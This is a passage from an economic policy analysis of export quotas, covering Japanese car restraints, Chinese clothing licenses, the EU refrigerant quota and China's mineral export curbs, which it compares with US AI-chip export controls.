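For the first three years the estimated tax is about zero, even though Japan filled its quota. Demand was weak, with the prime lending rate near 19% in 1981, so Japanese companies might not have sold many more cars without the limit. They also had a reason to ship cars they could not sell immediately, because a company that left its allocation unused risked getting a smaller one later. William Brock, the US trade representative, said the day after the deal that it would not restrict sales "enough to affect the price." On these estimates he was right for about three years, though City Journal criticizes him for the statement. A filled quota is therefore weak evidence that the quota limited sales, particularly when this year's shipments determine next year's licenses.

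In the late 1980s, imports fell well below the limit, yet the estimated tax from the quota peaked in 1987. Each company had its own allocation, so the limit may still have held back the most popular makes while other companies had licenses to spare. Alternatively, the estimates may attribute to the quota an effect of the exchange rate. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which should have made Japanese cars more expensive to import, but Berry and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that exchange rates had almost no effect on costs. If the true effect was larger, part of the estimated tax came from the exchange rate rather than the quota.

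The limit applied only to cars that crossed the border, so Japanese companies could avoid it by building in the United States. Honda made its first 1,500 cars there in 1982. By 1989 Japanese plants in the country were making 1.13 million cars a year, and in 1993 their output overtook exports. American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, a defense of the policy, credits the quota with eight assembly plants and more than 100,000 jobs within a decade. Some of this would have happened anyway. Honda had founded its US manufacturing subsidiary in 1978, and by then Volkswagen, which faced no quota, was already assembling cars in Pennsylvania. American politicians welcomed the new plants, but a country that restricts exports to limit what a rival can do would see this kind of avoidance as leakage.

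### Better cars under the cap

In theory, a cap on the number of units favors expensive models, while a percentage tariff does not. A quota license worth $1,000 adds 20% to the cost of a $5,000 car but only 10% to that of a $10,000 car.

Japanese compact trucks were outside the quota on cars, but the US tariff on them rose from 4% to 25% in August 1980. This allowed an unusually good test of how quotas and tariffs affect quality, because Japan was selling similar products to the same buyers under each. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) compared the cars and trucks from 1979 to 1985. It found substantial upgrading in the cars, as companies shifted toward larger and more powerful models, and no clear change in the trucks.

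To measure the upgrading, Feenstra used a hedonic regression, which splits a product's price into amounts for each of its features. He estimates in *Product variety trade and growth* that better features account for half of the increase in Japanese car prices between 1980 and 1985. He then used truck prices, corrected for the tariff, to estimate what the cars would have cost under free trade, and concluded that the quota added $1,000 per car by 1983 and 1984.

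Feenstra's figure is far higher than what Berry and colleagues found for those years. His assumes that car and truck prices would have moved together without trade policy, while theirs depends on a model of how companies set prices, and either assumption could be wrong. The upgrading is less in doubt because it shows up in the cars' specifications.

Buyers got additional features for the higher prices, but Feenstra argued in a later paper that they valued these features at less than such features had been worth before the quota. He estimated the resulting loss at between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading.

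Upgrading to better models under a quota was merely wasteful for cars, but for chips it would work against the purpose of the cap, because the exporting government worries most about the better chips. Even if the cap were counted in total processing performance (TPP), like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could upgrade whatever it leaves out, presumably by offering more memory per unit of computing power.

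### Who earned the rent on cars

MITI gave its licenses to the automakers for free, so the quota rent stayed in Japan. Estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten. Multiplying Berry and colleagues' equivalent tax for 1984 by that year's imports gives about $0.8 billion, and Feenstra's $1,000 per car gives about $2 billion. The Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History* cites a calculation by Jaime de Melo and David Tarr that removing the restraint in 1984 would have been worth $10 billion to the United States, including $8 billion in rent that went to Japanese producers.

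Some of the gain went to sellers the quota did not restrict. As Japanese cars became scarcer, European companies raised their American prices. In a 1988 study that Atsumi summarizes, Elias Dinopoulos and Mordechai Kreinin estimated that the US lost $3.4 billion to Europe in 1984 as a result, more than the $2.4 billion it lost to Japan. A country that caps its own chip exports may likewise raise the profits of foreign chipmakers that sell to the same customers.

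Berry and colleagues also simulated the market without the restraint. They estimated that the restraint raised American automakers' profits by about $10 billion over the 1980s and cost American consumers about $13 billion, for a net US loss of about $3 billion. They estimated that a tariff in place of the quota would have increased US welfare by about $8.3 billion, because the Treasury would have collected money that went to Japanese companies. The standard errors are about $7 billion on the automakers' profits, $7.5 billion on the net loss and $8.3 billion on the gain from a tariff. None of these three results is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the case for the tariff rests more on theory than on these estimates.

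In the simulations, Japanese companies' profits rose too. The limit kept them from undercutting each other, so it worked much like a cartel enforced by MITI. By contrast, the dominant seller in the invented chip market already restricted its own sales and lost slightly from a cap, so Nvidia has less reason to welcome a quota than Toyota had.

### China's clothing licenses

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement grew out of US restraints on Japanese textiles in the 1950s. It became a system of quotas on textiles and clothing that developing countries sold to the United States, the European Union, Canada and Turkey. After 1995 the importing countries had to abolish the quotas in four phases, and most left their most sensitive products until the last phase, on January 1, 2005. China became eligible for quota removal only after joining the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001.

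China's government decided which companies could export under its quotas. Officially, it rewarded those that had used their licenses successfully the year before. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) reports that the government also rewarded friends, especially in the 1980s. Companies run by people connected to the army received licenses in return for political support, and received more after the army backed the government in the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Selling a license was illegal, but some holders sold theirs on the black market. Others left theirs unused, until the government tightened its rules to prevent these practices.

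If officials had auctioned the licenses, the most productive companies could have bid the most and would have held them. The end of the quotas should then have helped those companies expand, and the newcomers should mostly have been weaker companies that could not afford a license before. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this prediction on 359 products that faced a quota in one or two of three markets (the United States, the European Union and Canada). Men's cotton pajamas, for example, were under quota in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. Comparing the same product across markets removes most other influences on Chinese exports, such as privatization, because they affected sales to every market.

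The prediction failed. When the quotas ended in 2005, the value of exports that had been under quota rose 119% in a year, compared with 29% for quota-free exports, and much of the growth came from companies new to the product and market. Relative to quota-free goods, existing exporters lost 12 percentage points of market share and state-owned companies lost 15. State-owned exporters of textiles and clothing were only a fifth to a third as productive as private ones. Quality-adjusted export prices fell by roughly a sixth, and 68% of that fall came from new exporters replacing old ones. Unadjusted prices fell somewhat more, which suggests that some exporters moved back to cheaper goods, the reverse of what the Japanese automakers had done, although the measured changes in quality were mostly not statistically significant.

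Khandelwal and colleagues simulated the industry under three systems to separate the cost of the quota from the cost of handing out licenses badly. The first had no quotas, the second auctioned the licenses, and the third awarded them by political connections. They had no record of how officials really chose, so they gave each simulated company a score for its connections and awarded licenses by score. They then adjusted the correlation between connections and productivity until newcomers accounted for 68% of the price fall, as in the real data, which required a correlation of only 0.15.

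| System | Average productivity of exporters |
|---|---|
| Licenses by political connections | 1.51 |
| Licenses by auction | 3.43 |
| No quotas | 4.21 |

Moving from the first system in the table to the last raises productivity by 2.70. The switch to an auction accounts for 1.92 (71%) of this gain, and ending the quotas accounts for the other 29%. By this estimate, China could have had most of the gain by auctioning the licenses while the quotas were still in force.

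The main doubt concerns subcontracting. A license holder may have exported clothes that another company made. If that company began exporting in its own name in 2005, it would appear in the records as a newcomer even though the same factory was making the clothes. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that even if they had overstated the role of newcomers by a factor of three, misallocation would still account for most of the gain, though the gain would be much smaller. They also acknowledge that officials may have had other aims, such as spreading employment across regions, in which case the estimate measures the loss from pursuing those aims.

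The allocation rule decided who profited. Japanese automakers got the rent in proportion to past sales, and well-connected Chinese companies got it partly through their connections. In their auction scenario, Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a license is worth about 10% of the export price, a considerable gain for a company that receives one for free. Chip licenses raise the same problem on the buyers' side. If officials in either country decide which Chinese companies may buy chips, the chips may go to the companies with the best connections rather than those that would use them best. The US government might accept that inefficiency, unless the best-connected buyers are also the closest to the Chinese military.

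### Chinese clothing sent through Africa

While quotas on Chinese clothing were still in force, the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) of 2000 let eligible African countries export clothing to the United States without quotas or duties. Such preferences normally come with rules of origin, which require that a certain part of the materials or the work come from the favored country. AGOA waived the requirement on materials for its poorer members, so Chinese fabric could enter the United States in clothing assembled in Lesotho or Kenya. African clothing exports to the United States rose quickly from 2001 and fell after the Multi-Fibre Arrangement ended. Exports to the European Union, which did not waive the requirement on materials, never grew in the same way.

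*The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports* (Rotunno, Vézina and Wang, 2013) examines how much of the clothing that African countries exported to the United States was really Chinese. Customs records do not identify such goods, so the paper compares two trade flows between 1996 and 2008: China's exports of each product to each African country, and that country's exports of the same product to the United States. If Chinese trousers are passing through Kenya, the two flows should rise and fall together.

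Many things can make two trade flows move together, so Rotunno and colleagues looked at where the link was strongest. Chinese companies had a reason to use the African route only for products whose US quota was nearly full, and could use it easily only in countries without rules of origin. The estimates in a manuscript version of the article give:

link = −0.012 + 0.005F + T × (0.023 + 0.063F)

Here F is the share of the US quota that China has filled, from 0 to 1, and T is 1 if a country may use foreign fabric and 0 otherwise. The link is the percentage rise in the African country's exports to the United States that accompanies a 1% rise in its imports from China. When the quota is full, the link is about 0.08 without rules of origin and slightly below zero with them.

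Part of this pattern could have an innocent explanation. Because quotas kept Chinese clothes out of the United States, China may have sold more of them to Africa, while African factories made the same types of clothes for American buyers. Both flows would then rise even if no garments went from China through Africa to the United States. But the same should have happened in Mauritius and South Africa, which made plenty of clothing and faced rules of origin for most or all of the period, and Rotunno and colleagues found no significant link there. If the cause were a general boom in certain products, exports to Africa from India, Turkey, South Korea and three European countries should also have predicted African sales to the United States, but they did not do so in the same way. The result also held when they added Chinese goods shipped through Hong Kong, and when they dropped the 85% of observations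 in which both flows were zero.

Another possibility is that African factories were really making the clothes, using Chinese materials. Rotunno and colleagues used a US table of each industry's inputs to estimate how much fabric and yarn the African exports would have required. China's textile shipments to these countries fell short of that amount and did not rise with it, so they concluded that the clothes had arrived nearly finished. This check is weaker than the others because American factories may use different inputs from African ones, and the fabric could have come from elsewhere. A survey of 23 Kenyan manufacturers cited in the manuscript found that they imported their fabric from parent companies in Pakistan, Taiwan and Sri Lanka as well as China and Hong Kong.

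The published article estimates that direct transshipment may account for around 22% of Africa's clothing exports between 2001 and 2008. The manuscript put the share at around half, with country figures ranging from 23% for Lesotho to 64% for Botswana. These figures are rough because they come from simulating trade without the quotas and with rules of origin everywhere. The gap between the two versions suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the calculation. There is much better evidence that Chinese clothes were transshipped through Africa than there is on the quantity.

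Trade data also cannot separate legal from illegal trade. A company that legally sewed the last seams in Lesotho left the same record as one that only changed the labels and forged a certificate of origin. Someone has to visit the factory to tell them apart. US inspectors visited factories in seven African countries in 2002, and in Botswana and Swaziland they reached a quarter of all factories. The legal route remains open because AGOA still allows exporters to use Chinese and Indian textiles, according to African Business' *Does AGOA's third country rule damage African textile production?* (2026).

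The same statistical method would be harder to use on smuggled chips. Clothing traders declared both legs of the journey to customs because they had to hide at most the clothes' origin. Chip smugglers have to hide the second leg, so an analyst would see only a surge of chips into a third country and would have to compare it with the number of data centers there that could plausibly use them.

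## The European quota on refrigerant gases

The European Union (EU) caps the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, because they warm the climate. The cap is meant to reduce the use of these gases, so every smuggled cylinder works against it. That purpose makes the HFC quota a closer parallel to chip controls than the limits on cars and clothing, which protected factories.

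### A cap weighted by harm

Manufacturers adopted HFCs in the 1990s to replace gases that destroy the ozone layer. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), EU emissions of HFCs and related gases almost doubled between 1990 and 2014, while emissions of all other greenhouse gases fell. A 2014 regulation therefore limited the quantity of HFCs that producers and importers could place on the EU market each year. The limit took effect in 2015, was down to 63% of its starting level in 2018 and was due to fall to 21% by 2030.

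The quota is measured in metric tons of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the weight of the gas multiplied by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. The multiplier is 3,922 for R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, and 1,430 for R-134a, which many car air conditioners use, so a ton of R-404A takes up 2.7 times as much quota as a ton of R-134a. Japanese automakers had responded to a cap on units by shipping more powerful cars, but gas importers shifted toward gases with a weaker warming effect. Between 2015 and 2019, HFC supply fell by 37% in weight and by 47% in CO2e. A chip cap measured in TPP relies on the same principle, although CO2e measures the harm from a gas much better than TPP measures the usefulness of a chip.

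Companies built up large stocks in 2014, which probably helps explain why prices barely changed in 2016. Prices began rising sharply in mid-2017, ahead of the 2018 cut, and peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. By late 2021 they had fallen to 2 to 7 times their 2014 level. They have since risen again, to roughly 10 times their pre-quota level, according to *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that sends undercover investigators to meet gas traders.

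### Free quota and shell companies

The Commission gave companies their quotas for free. Each established company's allocation depended mostly on its reference value, which was based on past sales. The Commission kept 11% of the total in a reserve for newcomers and, from 2018, for established companies that asked for more. It divided the reserve among all applicants, so each additional applicant reduced the others' shares. It recalculated the reference values every three years, so newcomers gradually became established companies.

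Higher HFC prices cost equipment owners about €1.7 billion a year between 2015 and 2019, nearly four times what they spent on switching to other technology. The Commission estimated that about 60% of this money went to gas producers, importers and distributors, and 40% to the service companies that refill equipment. China supplied about 70% of imports, but much of the rent presumably stayed in Europe because the EU gave the quota to its own producers and importers, whereas Japanese companies had kept the rent from the car quota.

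People could get more quota from the reserve by registering more companies. The number of bulk importers grew more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, and ACR Journal's *The true impact of illegal refrigerants* reports that it almost doubled between 2018 and 2019, from 895 to 1,694. Many importers had no apparent connection to the gas business. Some were shell companies with little more than a mailbox, and several could share one address and one owner. Anne Krueger described a similar competition for licenses, in which firms built unneeded factories, but registering a company costs much less.

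Shell companies made leakage harder to detect, although the gas they imported under valid quota was within the cap and so was not itself leakage. As applicants multiplied, the typical share of the reserve fell below the threshold for an independent audit, which was 10,000 tons of CO2e, or about 2.5 tons of R-404A. In 2021, 78% of quota holders, with 12.6% of the reported gas, did not need an audit. The main penalty for exceeding a quota was also weak against shells, because the Commission deducted twice the excess from the company's later allocations, which matters little to an owner who can abandon one company and register another.

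### Why the estimates of illegal trade disagree

| Source | Illegal trade | Method |
|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2019 | 16.3 million tons CO2e in 2018 (16% of quota) | Estimated total sales, minus quota |
| EFCTC, 2020 | up to 34 million tons CO2e in 2018 (33%) | Gaps and unusual growth in trade data |
| EIA, 2021 | up to 30 million tons CO2e a year (20–30%) | An estimated share, multiplied by the quota |
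| European Commission, 2019 and 2022 | no total | Comparison of company reports, customs data and Chinese data |
| OLAF, 2023 | almost 800 tons of gas over several years | Seizures and detentions |

EIA's *Doors Wide Open* (2019) estimated that companies had placed 117.4 million tons of CO2e of HFCs on the market in 2018, which was more than the quota. The companies' reports for 2018 were not yet available, so EIA extrapolated from earlier years. The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) later repeated the calculation with the actual reports. EU production was 35.3 million tons rather than 49.6 million, and the total was 100.2 million, slightly less than the quota.

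This correction applies only to gas that importers declared to customs. EIA had said from the beginning that smuggled gas would be additional. The Commission also found that companies had reported 111 million tons of imports for 2018, while customs had recorded 109 million. Because the two totals were so close, it concluded that most illegal gas must be evading customs and therefore missing from both.

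The European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), which represents gas producers, tried to estimate the amount of this undeclared gas using a trade database built by the consultancy Oxera. EFCTC (2020) found that China's recorded exports to the EU in 2018 exceeded the EU's recorded imports from China by 19 million tons of CO2e. It added 15 million tons because Chinese exports to neighboring countries had grown faster than normal demand could explain. Reaching EFCTC's total of 34 million tons requires assuming that all of this gas entered the EU illegally. Oxera said only that illegal trade "could be one of the reasons" for the discrepancies.

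The Commission had good reason to doubt the Chinese figures. They showed a large gap in 2016, when smuggling would have earned very little, and none in 2017, when prices were soaring. Smuggling should rise with the profit to be made, as it did with the Chinese clothes sent through Africa. Chinese exporters may also not know where a shipment will end up, and the data showed suspiciously little trade with landlocked countries such as Austria. The 34 million tons is therefore best read as the most that these two anomalies could explain. Total smuggling could have been higher, because gas that exporters also mislabeled in China would appear in neither set of records.

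EIA calculated its 2021 figure by applying a share of up to 30% to a quota of 100.3 million tons, so the figure is only as reliable as that share. EIA also cited a gap of 9.1 million tons between reported exports and imports in 2019, which has the same weaknesses as the Chinese comparison. All three organizations had a stake in the answer, because producers lose sales to smugglers, EIA campaigns for tougher rules and the Commission runs the quota.

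Seizures are known to have happened, but their volume depends as much on enforcement as on smuggling. OLAF (2023), the EU's anti-fraud office, counted almost 800 tons of illegal refrigerant from its joint operations "over the past few years" and did not estimate the whole market. EIA counted 545 tons seized in Europe in 2020, about 250 in 2023 and about 670 in 2024, the latest full year. Even if all 670 tons had been R-404A, they would amount to 2.6 million tons of CO2e, less than a tenth of EIA's highest estimate for illegal trade. According to EFCTC, the World Customs Organization recorded only 160 tons of HFC seizures in 2024, so the totals also depend on which seizures are reported to the organization counting them.

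The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 survey of car repair shops by the government of Hessen, a German state. It found that about 25% of the R-134a the shops used was illegal, and that 68% of respondents did not know whether quota covered their gas. The illegal share across the whole market is probably lower, because these shops often buy small bottles, a trade the Commission considers especially prone to smuggling.

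The cap seems to have worked even if the high estimates of smuggling are right. The EU's supply of all fluorinated gases was above 200 million tons of CO2e in 2017 and 42% lower in 2019. Adding 30 million tons of smuggled gas to the 2019 figure, and none to 2017, would still leave a fall of about a quarter. The Commission's estimate of emissions saved, 44 million tons up to 2019, is more open to doubt because its model leaves out illegal imports.

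### Routes around the quota

The simplest way to smuggle the gas is not to declare it. Traders told investigators for EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* (2024) that they paid bus and truck drivers to hide around ten cylinders at a time. Larger shipments went through customs under a false description, often as R-1234yf, a newer refrigerant that needs no quota. One Turkish company offered to declare full cylinders as empty.

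Licensed importers can also bring in more than their quota allows. In the early years many could do this openly, because customs officers could not see how much quota an importer had left, and some offices had no access to the registry. EIA's campaigner told TRT World that exceeding a quota is easier for a licensed trader and "so hard to prove." In 2025 the representative of an Italian distributor told undercover investigators that its parent company had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year, but that the distributor sold 6,000 to 7,000. Neither company was on the EU's list of quota holders, and both rejected EIA's account. If the representative was telling the truth, this is an example of the camouflage Pitt described.

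Smugglers had a third route through the transit rules. Goods crossing the EU on their way to another country need no quota, so a smuggler could declare a shipment as in transit and unload it inside the EU. In 2022, Spanish police broke up a network that had shipped HFCs from China to Valencia, supposedly on their way to a country outside the EU. They arrested 27 people and seized 110 tons of gas worth €11 million. The network had laundered some of its income through a fake travel agency, where customers' payments for gas were recorded as holiday bookings.

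Once gas is inside the EU, it can cross most borders without a customs check, and EU law does not require later sellers to show that quota covers it. Smugglers therefore prefer to bring it in where controls are weak, often through Bulgaria or Romania. Germany has required documents along the whole supply chain since 2021, but EIA wants an EU-wide system.

### How enforcement changed

A new regulation in 2024 scheduled a complete phase-out of HFCs by 2050 and closed several of these routes. It makes registration in the EU's F-gas Portal a license to import or export. It also requires member states to connect their customs systems to the portal from March 2025, which should let officers check an importer's remaining quota when the goods arrive. As of February 2026, EIA thought Belgium might be the only country that had made the connection. The regulation also limits transit procedures to designated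 customs offices with trained staff.

Legal and illegal gas are chemically identical, a problem that the rule on cylinders addresses. Smugglers favored cheap disposable cylinders, which the EU had kept off the market since 2007, and the new regulation also bans their use. An inspector who finds one has evidence of an offense without having to trace the gas. Becker and colleagues mentioned the argument that prohibiting a good has this advantage, which the EU obtained here by prohibiting the container. Traders adapted by using refillable cylinders that they never intended to refill, so the regulation now treats any cylinder without a return scheme as disposable. Compliance is poor. EIA examined 50 advertisements for HFCs on Facebook's marketplace in Poland and found that none openly offered to take cylinders back and 18 offered disposable ones.

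Since January 2025 the EU has also banned newly made R-404A for servicing refrigeration equipment, while allowing gas recovered from old equipment until 2030. Open sales have fallen, but sellers have begun to label new gas as recovered or as a permitted blend. Some of them can be identified because they charge less than the quota alone would cost. In mid-2025 quota cost about €16 per ton of CO2e, or roughly €62 per kilogram of R-404A, yet suspected illegal traders in Italy offered the gas at an average of €38. Price is a much weaker sign for R-134a, because these traders asked €28 per kilogram, which is more than the quota cost of about €23.

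To deter shell companies, the regulation requires newcomers to have three years of experience in trading or servicing the gases, and allows only one company per address. It also charges €3 for each ton of CO2e of quota, as EFCTC's *F-Gas Regulation* explains. At the mid-2025 price, the quota of about 43 million tons was worth almost €700 million a year, and the charge would collect about €130 million of that. The charge takes part of the rent without changing the amount sold, but it is a weak deterrent to shell companies. According to one trader, a small company can expect about 5,000 tons of quota, which would cost €15,000 and be worth €80,000. The experience and address rules will probably deter shell companies more than the charge does.

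Taxing HFCs does not prevent evasion either. Spain has taxed them since 2014, and the tax roughly doubles the price of R-134a. One trader admitted to listing France as the destination of his shipments to avoid the tax.

Policing a quota takes many more people than running it. The Commission needed the equivalent of five full-time staff for the quota system and other central parts of the 2014 regulation. National authorities spent about 58,000 working days a year, or some 260 full-time jobs, on the regulation as a whole, and this may not include all inspections. The work is likely to grow, since the quota will fall to about 22 million tons in 2027 and the price of legal gas will probably rise.

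### How far the comparison with chips holds

Licensed and smuggled H200s are physically identical, as are legal and smuggled cylinders of R-134a. In both cases inspectors must rely on paperwork to tell them apart, and a licensed buyer can mix legal and smuggled goods. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because they carry serial numbers and stay in one piece. A registry would therefore be more informative for chips than for a gas that ends up in millions of air conditioners. But the EU polices a market on its own territory, where member states can raid warehouses and survey repair shops, which American inspectors cannot do in China.

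The EU wanted high HFC prices to push users toward other refrigerants, and they did. High prices for Nvidia chips similarly push Chinese buyers toward Huawei, but the US government does not want them to switch.

The largest difference is that refrigerant leaks away and users have to replace it, whereas chips accumulate. An annual quota on gas therefore limits roughly what users consume each year, while an annual cap on chips limits only the additions to a stock that remains useful for years. The buyer's computing power can grow even if the cap stays the same, and chips smuggled in one year add to it for several more. A supermarket also needs its refrigerant on site, whereas a Chinese company can rent chips in another country, which a quota on shipments to China would not count.

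## China's quotas and bans on mineral exports

China, the main target of US chip controls, also restricts its own mineral exports. Until 2015 it capped and taxed exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and lamps. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of three other minerals: gallium, germanium and antimony. In both cases China dominated world supply, as the United States and its allies do for AI chips.

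### Rare-earth quotas and the 2010 cut

China's share of world rare-earth mining rose from 27% in 1990 to about 97% in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Rare Earth Industry and Export Regime* (2012). The government introduced export quotas in 1999 and added duties in 2007, at first 10% and later 15% to 25%. Only licensed companies could export, and their number fell from 59 in 2006 to 31 in 2011.

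For years the quotas were loose. Erickson (2019) cites Dacha Capital data showing that exporters used 66% of the quota in 2008 and 53% in 2009, during the financial crisis. SMM's *China Reduces Rare Earth Export Quota by 72%* (2010) reports that in July 2010 the government cut the second-half allocation from 28,417 metric tons to 7,976. That left 30,259 tons for the whole year, still more than exporters had shipped in 2009 by Dacha's figures, but demand had since recovered. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and reports followed that China had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan, its largest customer.

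The average price of US imports from China rose from $5.60 per kilogram in January 2010 to $158 in September 2011, then fell to $47 by February 2012. In the last quarter of 2011, buyers inside China paid much less per kilogram.

| Oxide | Price in China | Export price | Gap | Gap as % of Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | $20.70 | $59.30 | $38.60 | 187% |
| Lanthanum | $18.30 | $66.50 | $48.20 | 263% |
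| Samarium | $14.50 | $95.30 | $80.80 | 557% |
| Neodymium | $122.80 | $244.20 | $121.40 | 99% |
| Dysprosium | $1,085.40 | $2,032.10 | $946.70 | 87% |
| Terbium | $1,765.10 | $2,973.90 | $1,208.80 | 68% |

The gap is larger in percentage terms for the cheap metals, as one would expect from a quota measured by weight. The quota on Japanese cars similarly affected cheap models most. In 2012 China began setting separate quotas for light rare earths and for medium and heavy ones.

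Even a 25% duty on the full export price would explain only about half of the price gap for neodymium. Normally the rest would be quota rent, but exporters shipped only about 18,600 tons in 2011 against a quota of 30,184, and a license should be worth little when so many go unused. The government reportedly set minimum export prices that year, which may explain the rest, since a price floor keeps foreign buyers' costs high even when the quota isn't filled. The duty went to the treasury and most of the remaining gap presumably went to licensed exporters, while Chinese manufacturers had cheaper materials than their foreign competitors.

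### How much rare earth was smuggled

The newspaper *China Business News*, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that smugglers took 20,000 tons of rare earths out of China in 2008, a third of all that left the country. Exporters did not use the whole quota that year, so it can hardly have been the main cause of the smuggling. Smugglers were also avoiding the export duty, and China had many unlicensed mines with output to sell. A Chinese customs official quoted in the American Ceramic Society's *Smuggling blights rare earths industry* blamed foreign demand and high duties.

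*Situation and Policies of China's Rare Earth Industry* (State Council Information Office of China, 2012) compares trade records instead. Imports from China recorded by foreign customs exceeded exports recorded by Chinese customs by 35% in 2006, 59% in 2007 and 36% in 2008. With legal exports of 33,000 to 40,000 tons, the 2008 gap was between 12,000 and 14,000 tons, well under the newspaper's figure. The two figures are compatible because trade records can miss some smuggling entirely, as with refrigerants.

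For 2011 the English text puts the foreign figure "1.2-fold over the Chinese figure," which is ambiguous. If foreign customs recorded 1.2 times as much, the gap was about 3,700 tons, but if they recorded 120% more, it was about 22,300. *Smuggling of Rare Earths Outside of China Continues to Increase* argues for the smaller number because makers of catalysts and glass polish had cut their purchases so far that there could not have been buyers for nearly 40,000 tons. A fall from 36% to 20% is surprising, though, because smuggling had never been more profitable than in 2011. The highest estimate, 30,000 to 40,000 tons a year, came from the Chinese Society of Rare Earths, according to Montgomery's article for Rare Earth Investing News, which also names Japan as a main destination.

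### What foreign users and miners did

Companies that used rare earths reacted faster than miners. Toyota worked on a hybrid-car motor without rare-earth magnets, General Electric designed wind turbines that needed less of the metals, and the chemical company W.R. Grace sold a refining catalyst that contained less of them.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, tested whether this pattern was general. They scored each manufacturing industry by how much of each rare earth it needed, including through its suppliers, and by how hard each metal was to replace. They then used a language model to assign about 30,000 rare-earth patents to industries and identify those that made better use of the metals or avoided them. Outside China, such patents rose sharply in the most exposed industries after 2010, by more than patenting in general. Exports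 from those industries also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained 0.35 percentage points of annual export growth between 2010 and 2018, compared with 2002 to 2009 and with other industries in the same country. China's own rare-earth-intensive industries had no similar gain.

Some of this growth may have had other causes. Wind turbines and hybrid cars use a lot of rare earths, and governments were promoting both in the same years. Alfaro and colleagues built a measure of subsidies to account for this, but it counts policies rather than money spent.

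They also simulated a Chinese export tax on rare earths. With technology held fixed, China gains a great deal and other countries lose considerably. When companies can innovate in response, China's gain is modest and the losses elsewhere almost disappear. People who expect chip controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking also assume that restrictions spur innovation, although the companies in this study mostly learned to use less of the restricted input, not to produce it.

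Production outside China grew slowly. Lynas, an Australian company, started its processing plant in Malaysia in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, but its owner went bankrupt and it closed again until 2018. China still produced 86% of world output in 2013, according to Asia Briefing.

Other companies responded by moving to China, where the metals were cheaper. Intematix, a Californian maker of lighting materials, built a factory there, and Toyota planned to make hybrid-car components there. A Japanese newspaper reported that Chinese officials had told Japanese companies to move production to China if they wanted a stable supply. Unlike Honda, which had moved production into the country protecting its market, these companies moved into the country withholding the material.

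### The WTO ruling

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China defended the duties as environmental protection and the quotas as conservation of an exhaustible resource. According to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, the WTO panel rejected both defenses in March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld the panel's significant findings that August.

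The WTO panel accepted that a country may decide how much to mine. But dividing metal already on the market between foreign and domestic buyers does not save any ore. China said it feared that foreigners would buy up the whole supply. The panel found this unlikely, since Chinese users consumed up to 80% of it and would surely compete for more. The panel also found it hard to see why a conservation quota would treat scarce and abundant metals alike.

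China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties in May, about three years after the complaint. The quotas mattered little by then, because exports had been below them for several years, according to BOFIT's *China eases export restrictions of rare earth metals* (2015). Export permits replaced the quotas, so the government could still restrict shipments case by case.

### The ban of December 2024

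China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023, and later for antimony. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* prohibited exports of any dual-use item to US military users or for military purposes. Under the same notice, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States are "in principle" not permitted, which amounts to a presumption of denial. The notice also makes anyone, in any country, liable for passing such Chinese goods on to Americans. According to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, this was the first time China had used the extraterritorial powers in its export control law.

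Antimony soon reached the United States by other routes. *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony and have one smelter each, and Mexico's reopened only in April. Both had also become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tons to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously imported most of its antimony from the subsidiary's Chinese parent. The shipping records do not identify where the metal came from, but it is difficult to think of a source other than China on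 that scale.

The ban's effect on gallium is harder to judge. The head of an American metals company told Reuters that he received about 200 kilograms a month from China, relabeled as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent through another Asian country. He wanted 500 but thought larger shipments would attract attention. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) attributes the 2025 rise in total US imports to recycling rather than to a failure of the ban. The imports came mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recycle gallium from chip factories' waste, and China's recorded exports of the unwrought metal to all countries fell by 94%. Those records would miss relabeled gallium, but prices support the paper's explanation. Gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its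 price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

The difference between the two metals probably comes from what China allowed other countries to buy. China kept exporting antimony to Thailand and Mexico, so traders there had a supply to resell. It exported so little gallium to any country that traders had far less to divert.

### The suspension and the position in December 2026

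Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House said China would issue general licenses for these minerals, which it called "the de facto removal of controls" imposed since 2023. But China's own notice only suspended the second clause of the ban for a year, leaving the military clause and the ordinary license requirement in place.

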